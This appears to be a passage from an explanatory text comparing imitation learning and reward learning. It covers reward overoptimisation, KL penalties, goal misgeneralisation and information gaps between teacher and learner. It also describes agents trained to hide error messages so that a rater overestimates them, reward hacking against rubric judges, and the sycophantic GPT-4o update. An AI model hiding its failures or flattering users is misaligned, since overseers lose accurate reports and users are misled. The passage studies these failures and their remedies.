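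Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers should therefore help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds βd ln k to the gold score. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, two rounds add 0.35 over a single round and four add 0.69, so each further round adds less. Wang and colleagues also report that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

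The gold model is only a stand-in for human preferences, so these curves don't measure any gap between what raters choose and what people want. A false behavioural model, for example, would distort both the gold model and the proxy.

### Newer reward models

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, and they found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat each possible answer as having its own independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons includes at most 2M answers and carries no information about any others. The best that anybody can do with it is to pick the best of those answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. They prove that the average gain over the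 initial policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons cap the gain at 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 cap it at 5.2. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: K should be about ln(pM), so ten times the data justifies only 2.3 more nats.

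The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the safer conclusion is that returns to data diminish sharply, whatever the exact formula. The result held when noise reversed a third of the gold model's labels. However, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the initial model had already written. They did not train a policy, which could drift to answers the initial model would almost never give, and they did not use human judgements.

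In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a kind of reward that has become common for open-ended tasks. A language model judge checks each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Every 20 training steps, the judge that supplied the reward and a stronger judge both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions.

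On medical questions, both judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. The stronger judge is fallible, as the gold model was. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, though a bias that changes with the policy could.

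To remedy this, they leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Research: peak | Research: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
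| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. With half the criteria left out, the research score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, and stopping at the peak would have worked better than any of the three runs. Stopping there requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much.

Direct alignment methods also suffer from overoptimisation, even though they train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

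Still, optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

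### Keeping the policy near a reference

The usual defence is to charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average learned reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the price. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most popular form of regularisation, in use in most RLHF systems as of 2026. The policy that maximises the expression gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(learned reward / λ). An answer that the reference policy rarely gives therefore needs a much higher learned reward to become common.

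For the robot and its three places to leave a parcel, the formula gives:

| λ | Porch | Gate | Flower bed | Learned reward | True quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 3.9 |

At λ = 0.05 the penalty works well. The robot stops leaving parcels by the gate, which the learned reward correctly scores lower, and the flower bed's small advantage doesn't outweigh the penalty. At λ = 0.005 the penalty is too weak. The learned reward is nearly the same in both rows, so the shopkeeper can't tell from it that anything is wrong.

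The penalty does offer a limited guarantee. If the true quality of the reference policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average quality of a policy within K nats of the reference policy can't differ from the reference average by more than σ√(2K). This is half of Aouad and colleagues' bound, and the same argument limits losses as well as gains. At 2 nats, the average can move by at most two standard deviations in either direction. The penalty therefore limits the harm from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one equally, but it doesn't improve the reward itself.

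Limiting KL divergence from the reference policy is a weaker guard against rare disasters than it might seem. Within a budget of 5 nats, a policy can raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to about 41%. Fluri and colleagues prove a matching result for RLHF with a KL penalty. If every prompt has a bad answer that the reference policy is unlikely enough to give, then comparisons of that policy's own answers are not safe data. Fluri and colleagues expect this condition to hold in practice because language models give nearly all possible answers a tiny probability. They also prove that training with a penalty is sure to beat the reference policy if the data cover everything, the reference policy leaves room for improvement, and the reward error is small enough.

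Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of optimising a learned reward depends heavily on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a large one shrinks more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers mistakenly gets a learned reward of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time gains 10 points of learned reward, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.006 nats. The other 99.9% of its answers are unchanged, so average true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high learned reward while being no more useful than the reference policy.

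With light-tailed errors, by contrast, relaxing the penalty raises the true quality without limit, provided that the error is unrelated to quality and quality has no ceiling. Neither condition holds for the parcels, which is why a weak penalty ruins them. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models whose errors looked light-tailed, but they warn that the errors of future models may not be.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a different penalty, the χ² divergence, which depends on the square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 0.1% adds about 1 to this penalty, compared with 0.006 for the KL divergence, so the trick above incurs a much larger penalty.

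In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty was no better than stopping training early. The gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

### Reusing a learned reward

Regularisation can also hide a bad reward, because we can't see what the reward would favour elsewhere if the policy never strays far. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this by reusing rewards. They first trained a policy, the *sampler*, together with a reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did. Once the sampler performed well, they froze the reward, trained a new policy, the *relearner*, on it from scratch, and measured the relearner's performance by the true reward.

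In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged creature learns to run, the relearner often did badly even when the sampler had done well. The researchers varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more training, the sampler improved but the relearner got worse. They suggest that a well-trained sampler runs well almost all the time, so few of the comparisons used to train the reward model involve stumbling or learning to get going. A new policy stumbles at first, and the reward model guides it poorly at that stage.

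A second experiment shows the mechanism more directly. In a small grid with two rooms, the true reward is for staying in the inner room. The sampler stayed there, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and the reward network mistakenly gave some squares in it a high reward. Some relearners went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks removed the problem, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. If five networks make independent errors, averaging cuts the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, while the reward they agree on stays the same. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the networks share, which may be why Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of language reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

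The experiments used simple tasks and simulated preferences, and the effect of longer sampler training did not appear in the grid. But they are another reason to doubt that a learned reward transfers better than a policy. Testing the reward requires training a new policy on it, because a sampler's success is evidence only about the sampler.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, try to make rewards transfer by tying them to what the person was trying to do. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee around a laptop. The reward may come to penalise laptops, when the point was to keep liquids away from electronics. GIFT works as follows:

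1. A language model compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes, and writes a sentence describing the intent behind the difference. The person never states it.
2. In a new scene, the language model decides which objects matter for that intent.
3. The system treats each relevant object as if it were the matching object from training, and every other object as a distraction.
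4. The old reward, unchanged, scores the translated scene.

The reward therefore never has to score a new object. If the demonstrations show a paintbrush going into a bag, and the system infers that the intent is to pack art supplies, it treats modelling clay as it would a paintbrush, but doesn't do the same for a toothbrush. On four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, the system was more accurate than methods that match objects by appearance or name at predicting which of two movements the person would prefer. The improvement over the next best method was about 20% on the two harder tasks and 7% on the other two.

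The approach moves the risk to the language model, which may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow. Amin and colleagues don't yet have a way for it to signal uncertainty. Their tests also involve little optimisation. In the trials with a real arm, for instance, the reward only had to rank four candidate movements. It is still unclear whether a strong optimiser would find objects that the language model misclassifies.

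### When the reward is right and the policy is not

A policy can also pursue the wrong aim when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

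Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it competently pursues a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, it would have earned full reward by pursuing either the colour or the shape.

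The mistake resembles that of the clone that brakes when the dashboard light comes on, and it is easy to confuse with overoptimisation. We can tell the two apart by scoring the failed behaviour with the reward used in training. In CoinRun, running past the coin scores 0, so the reward is correct and the problem is in the policy. The reward is wrong in the parcel example, because it gives the flower bed the highest score.

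The remedies therefore differ. Neither a more accurate reward nor a KL penalty during training would help the CoinRun agent, whose reward was already perfect. But placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Similarly, if the customer's door is at the far end of every street where the delivery robot trains, the shopkeeper should put the door elsewhere on a few of them.

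## When teacher and learner differ in ability or information

Some failures would remain even with a flawless teacher and unlimited data. They arise because the teacher can do something the learner can't, or because one of them sees something the other doesn't.

### Copying a faster teacher

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano gives an example of a gap in ability. A person trains a robot to stack blocks. She stacks them in about 3 seconds on 95% of her attempts, and the pile collapses on the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way she does.

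One natural measure of how well the robot copies the human is the KL divergence, KL(robot ‖ human), which averages the log of the ratio of the robot's probability to the human's.

- If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3 nats.
- If the robot stacks the blocks slowly on even one attempt in a thousand, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks slowly and her probability is zero.

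The closest imitation is therefore to fail every time. Failing every time also gives the robot its best chance (5%) of doing what the person does on a given attempt, and Christiano adds that it makes the two hardest to tell apart. None of the policies the robot could follow ever produces a fast stack, so the log loss used in behavioural cloning is infinite for all of them and can't help choose between them. If an engineer dropped the recordings that the robot can't reproduce, only the failures would be left.

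The person wants a slow, successful stack, which she never demonstrates. An engineer could get this by comparing only where the blocks end up. A robot that worked slowly and stacked the blocks on 95% of attempts would then match her perfectly. But that comparison already assumes that the final position matters and the speed doesn't, which is information about the goal. Christiano doubts that imitation has an easy and principled way around this problem.

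Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximising a score. The score could measure outcomes, as in IRL, or a rater could judge how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. With 1 point for a standing pile and a penalty of 0.01 per second, a slow stack scores 0.9 and a collapse scores less than zero, so the robot stacks the blocks every time. Because maximisation has problems of its own, he also thinks it is worth trying to repair imitation.

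*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the teacher adapt to the learner. The robot learns much as in GAIL, by trying to make a classifier mistake its attempts for the person's. Meanwhile, the person finds out how the classifier recognizes her demonstrations and changes them to look more like the robot's. She must still complete the task every time.

This solves the block problem because the person slows down to 10 seconds to avoid being identified by her speed. The robot can then copy her successes without anyone having to write down a reward.

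In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano applies the idea to a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to be classified as human then chases stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score in other ways. Having the person ignore the stars and retraining the classifier fixes this. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm has a similar structure, but it rules out the problem by assuming that the learner can optimise any candidate reward as well as the expert can.

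Meeting halfway works only for tasks that both parties can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, she can't use this method to teach it to cross a room, even though each could cross it alone. She also has to understand the classifier well enough to see how it distinguishes her behavior from the robot's. Christiano reports no experiments, but he says researchers already do something similar informally when they pick tasks and methods that their systems can imitate.

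### What flawless demonstrations leave out

Researchers often create information gaps deliberately. They train a teacher program in simulation with full access to the state, because that is easier, and then train a student program to copy it using only a camera. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a sufficient condition for the student to match the teacher exactly, which is that the teacher's action does not depend on its extra information once we know what the student sees.

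If the condition fails, there is a limit on how often the two can agree. Suppose the shopkeeper has read the address and the robot sees two identical doors. If she goes to the left door on 60% of trips, the robot matches her most often by always going left, and it agrees with her 60% of the time. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) points out that this limit depends only on how ambiguous the learner's observations are, so a better network or training method can't raise it.

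A teacher that already has the information also never demonstrates how to gather it. Mammadov and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the teacher sees every neighbouring square and moves to the goal without turning. The student sees only three squares in front of it, so it has to turn to look around, but the demonstrations never include turning. *Racing the Clock* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, notes that a high-performing expert may not be the best teacher for a student with partial information.

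Mammadov and colleagues propose RAIL, which restricts the teacher while it is still learning. Two encoder networks, one for the teacher and one for the student, map their views of the same moment into a shared representation. Training pulls matching views together and pushes views of different moments apart, which favours information that both sides have. The teacher then learns a policy by reinforcement learning from this representation alone, and the student later uses the same policy with its own encoder. The reward must not influence the encoders, because information that only the teacher has would help it get more reward and would leak back into the representation. The paper reports that RAIL substantially reduces the gap between teacher and student and outperforms strong baselines in several simulated environments.

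The shopkeeper can't forget an address she has read, but she could steer the robot remotely from its camera picture, without seeing the order slip. Her demonstrations would then include looking for the house number.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Christiano thought the teacher's extra information was a minor problem, since a system can predict what she would do from its own sensor readings alone. That works for a single decision, but *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains that it can fail badly over a series of decisions.

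Suppose half the customers want all their parcels left in the porch and half want them by the gate. The shopkeeper learns each customer's wish from a phone call, and she uses the right place 90% of the time. Each delivery gets a good or a bad rating. The rating is good 70% of the time if the place was right and 30% if it was wrong. A clone learns from unlimited recordings that include the places and ratings but not the phone calls.

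With a new customer, the clone picks the porch half the time. Suppose it does and gets a bad rating. In the recordings, when the shopkeeper's first delivery went to the porch and got a bad rating, the porch was still right for 79% of those customers. The clone therefore picks the porch again with 74% probability. The table shows what happens if it keeps using the porch and keeps getting bad ratings.

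| Bad ratings so far, all for the porch | Probability that the porch is right, if the clone treats its choices as the shopkeeper's | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parcel delivered, no rating yet) | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 94% | 16% |
| 3 | 98% | 7% |

The middle column would be right for the shopkeeper, because if she kept using the porch despite bad ratings, she would probably have a good reason. The robot picked the porch at random, so its choice is no evidence about what the customer wants. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake *self-delusion*. Write θ for the customer's wish, a for the place and o for the rating. The two calculations are:

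- middle column: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
- correct column: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The term "do(a)" marks the choice as an intervention, which the robot made without knowing θ. The robot should therefore leave out P(a | θ), the shopkeeper's probability of choosing that place, and update only on the rating.

A better teacher makes the delusion worse. If the shopkeeper never made a mistake, the clone would be certain after its first delivery that the porch was the right place, and no rating could change that. If she used the right place only 60% of the time, three bad ratings would lower the clone's probability that the porch was right to 21%.

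Ortega and colleagues ran both calculations on a game with five slot machines and a teacher who picked the best machine 60% of the time. Over twenty rounds, the uncorrected version mostly repeated a wrong choice in two of its three runs, while the corrected version settled on the best machine in all three of its runs. These runs illustrate the delusion but are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

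The remedy is to train the robot on the shopkeeper's answers about histories that contain the robot's own choices, much as DAgger does. Those choices carry no information about the customer's wish, so the robot learns not to treat them as evidence. DAgger's usual advantage shrinks as the clone's predictions become nearly perfect, but self-delusion persists however much recorded data or capacity the clone has.

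This training needs a teacher who knows the hidden fact and can answer questions about the robot's own deliveries. Ortega and colleagues call learning the same thing from recordings alone an open problem. If the recording shows a delivery to the porch and the robot chooses the gate, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that starts at the gate doesn't help, because it may come from a customer with a different wish. A designer with only recordings therefore has to add assumptions about what is hidden. The delusion does little harm when the robot's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

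A learner that can practise doesn't always need to ask the teacher. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks where a long enough history reveals the hidden fact and early mistakes are recoverable. They prove that DAgger can then match the expert's average reward in the long run, if the candidate policies include a suitable one. The same guarantee covers methods such as GAIL, which don't query the expert. Cloning has no such guarantee, because its early mistakes can affect the rest of the episode.

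They also tested the two calculations on a five-armed version of the slot-machine game, varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. The corrected learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. A small change in the reliability of either the expert or the feedback could make the uncorrected learner fail. When it failed, it was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 rounds and was right one time in five. It succeeded over a wider range of feedback reliability when the expert made more mistakes, which fits the porch example.

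In another test, a simulated runner had to reach a target speed that only the expert could see. The learner observed whether it was above or below the target, so its recent history contained evidence of the target speed. Yet adding the last five steps to the input made the clone perform worse, while DAgger's performance did not decline. Swamy and colleagues averaged only four training runs per method. The clone's failure resembles that of the car that keeps braking, except that here the learner lacks information the expert has.

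A fact hidden from both teacher and learner causes a different problem. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats such facts as noise that contaminates the demonstrations. For example, if a gust of wind pushes the shopkeeper to the left, the recording shows a step she never intended.

### When the rater sees less than the policy

An imitator has problems when it has less information than its teacher, while a reward learner has problems when it has more information than the person judging it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of what happened and scores what she thinks probably happened. RLHF then finds the policy that looks best to her. Unlike the people who misjudged the ice in Elfie's game, she may hold reasonable beliefs but lack the information she needs.

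Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong, both by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the rater overestimates the policy's results by more, on average, and the policy looks better to her.
- *Overjustification*: the rater underestimates the policy's results by less, on average, but its true results are worse.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and no policy that looks best is actually best, then any policy that looks best must show at least one of the two effects. The same problem affects methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

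Their main example is a software agent that has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also hide any error messages, in which case failure subtracts 6. The rater sees only the log. If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried the second package, failed and hidden the errors.

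The table compares a package that installs successfully 50% of the time with one that does so 10% of the time. It also varies the rater's suspicion, the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

| What the agent does after the driver | 50% success: true value | 50% success: value to a rater with 50% suspicion | 10% success: true value | 10% success: value to a rater with 90% suspicion |
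|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries the package, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the package works half the time, the best choice is to try it with errors visible, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values its log at −2, halfway between −5 and the 1 point for stopping. The learned policy therefore hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation.

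When the package works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop. But stopping leaves a log that the suspicious rater values at −4.4, which is worse than a visible failure at −4. The learned policy therefore tries the package with errors visible, mostly because this shows the rater that nothing is hidden. This behavior, called overjustification, reduces true value by 3.5 points.

The first problem goes away when the human's suspicion is above 83%, because the visible attempt then looks best. In the second case, no level of suspicion would make the agent stop. If the agent tries the package with errors hidden, the log either matches the one left by stopping or shows a success, so trying always looks better than stopping.

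A more direct remedy is to let the rater see more. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing full observations, which are harder to obtain, with easier partial ones, and the example gives a rough idea of how many full ones might be needed. Suppose the rater gives numerical scores, sometimes inspects the computer itself, and the learned reward averages all her scores. In the first case, she would have to inspect more than two thirds of the runs before hiding errors no longer gave an advantage. In the second, she would have to inspect about 35% before stopping looked best. A learner that knew which scores followed an inspection could give those more weight and would need fewer inspections.

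Another option is to tell the learner what the rater sees and believes, so that it can infer the reward from her answers. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases, including the two in the table. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because several rewards with different best policies still fitted the answers.

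The remaining ambiguity comes from successful installations, which leave the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the rater considers these two cases equally likely when she sees that log. Her answers then determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true value of each is 11, but her answers would fit equally well if success were worth 1 when an error would have been visible and 21 when it would have been hidden. A policy trained on those values would hide its errors. Unlike potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this ambiguity can change it.

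When the rater's answers determine the value of every outcome, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the beliefs attributed to the rater causes only a small error in the learned values. But nobody has a full list of a real person's beliefs, and a rater probably thinks about a few important features, not the whole state of a computer. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the rater question the policy about what happened, though getting reliable answers from it is an unsolved problem.

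A clone has no incentive to hide errors, because its training doesn't reward a clean log. If the person who demonstrates the installation leaves her errors visible, the clone will too. But if somebody keeps only the demonstrations with clean logs, recordings with hidden errors may pass the filter while those with visible errors don't, and the clone then learns to hide errors.

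## What language model training shows about the two approaches

Developers of language models use imitation and reward learning on the same system, one after the other. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT:

1. Start with a base model that has already learned from a very large amount of text.
2. Train it on a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
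3. Give the model prompts and let it write its own responses. Reward signals rate these, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated responses more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning of text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reinforcement learning stage maximises a mixture of rewards. According to OpenAI, these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answers.

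A fault in the finished chatbot could come from either stage, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one stage and hold the other fixed.

### Invented answers

Suppose the shopkeeper fine-tunes a chatbot on 1,000 of her replies to customers who asked when a parcel would arrive. She looked up each date in an order book that the chatbot can't see. She answered Tuesday in 60% of the replies and Thursday in the other 40%. The chatbot learns to match her proportions, so if nothing in a customer's question hints at the day, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It will sound as certain as she did, because she never wrote "I don't know".

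The shopkeeper's replies were all true, but she had information the learner lacks, as with the two identical doors. The same problem can arise with general knowledge when the example answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in its earlier training.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using the base model PaLM 2-S and factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model already had, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts. Another 24% were "highly known", meaning that the most likely answer was correct all ten times.

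They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets from different categories and tested it on other questions. They compared stopping early, when the model scored best on a separate set of questions, with continuing for 50 passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All test questions: stopped early | All test questions: 50 passes | Highly known facts: stopped early | Highly known facts: 50 passes |
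|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The worrying result is at the bottom right of the table. After long training on facts it didn't know, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. The training answers were all true, and none concerned the facts in the test.

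The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, which is why stopping early avoids most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results of all their mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

If half the training examples are unknown facts, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones should score 40.1%. If training continues until it has learned them all, the score falls to 36.4%. Removing the unknown examples also prevented most of the harm without lowering the best score.

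These figures measure accuracy, which Gekhman and colleagues use as a proxy for how often a model makes things up. That seems reasonable for short factual questions, where a wrong answer is usually made up, but the experiment doesn't measure how a model behaves in a long conversation.

Later work suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts depends on how those facts are grouped. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a small model some of these biographies before fine-tuning, so they knew which facts it had seen. When all the fine-tuning questions of one type (say, subjects of study) were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about. Accuracy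 also fell, but by less, on other types and on real-world questions.

The researchers then varied the proportion of questions about unfamiliar people. The damage was slight when these were a small share of the questions on a topic, say, 50 of 1,000 questions about what people studied. It was severe when the researchers deleted the rest, although the number of new facts was the same. A company that adds a small file of facts about its new products could easily create the second situation.

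Dang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Training on unfamiliar people lowered the attention to the person's name, and accuracy fell with it. This makes sense because a name the model has never seen doesn't help predict the answer. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored the attention and much of the accuracy.

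Dang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If so, the shopkeeper could replace the dates in her examples with "I'll have to check the order book", so that the chatbot imitates something it can do.

Reinforcement learning offers another remedy. Suppose a correct date earns 1 point, a wrong one −2 and "I don't know" 0. Naming a date then beats "I don't know" on average only if the chatbot is more than two thirds sure, so at 60% it should say "I don't know". But this requires a reward that detects wrong dates. A rater who can't see the order book may also prefer the confident answer, and a reward model trained on such ratings will learn to score confident answers higher.

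### An update that flattered its users

The clearest public case of a reward going wrong in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI said the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

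In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained in a longer account that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

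It is easy to see how changes could be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The total is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.725 | 0.600 |
| 35% | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| 45% | 0.665 | 0.680 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight, starting from 25%, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Both together put the flattering answer ahead, and a policy that maximises the total then flatters every time. (A penalty for moving away from the earlier model would soften the switch.)

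OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The new model generally did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and decided to go ahead based on the users' reactions.

The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses, and usage patterns. Thumbs-up ratings are the same kind of data as the new reward, so if users reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in the trial. A good trial result is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. The shopkeeper would have the same problem if she judged the robot's parcel deliveries by the photographs that had misled its reward model.

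Still, OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, and no published experiment supports it. The company says only that the changes "may have played a part", and adds that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse. Outsiders cannot tell from this account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed.

Imitation can pick up the same bias, though less of it. Suppose 20% of a set of recorded answers are flattering, and users approve of 90% of the flattering answers and 50% of the honest ones. If the company fine-tunes a model on only the approved answers, 31% of its training data will be flattering. One round of imitation therefore raises flattery to 31%, whereas maximising users' approval raises it to 100%.

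### Practice against examples

Reinforcement learning also has a good record on new problems. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared it directly with imitation on two tasks. In a card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows written directions through city streets.

The researchers fine-tuned the model Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and made two copies. One received more fine-tuning and the other received reinforcement learning, with equal amounts of computing. They then tested both copies on changed tasks. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the copies had to answer with "left" or "right" instead of compass directions. The researchers also tried cards of a different colour and streets in other cities.

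| Change at test time | Before the split | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards shown as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, streets shown as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
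| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The scores for new direction words are the share of correct steps, so they aren't comparable with the card scores.)

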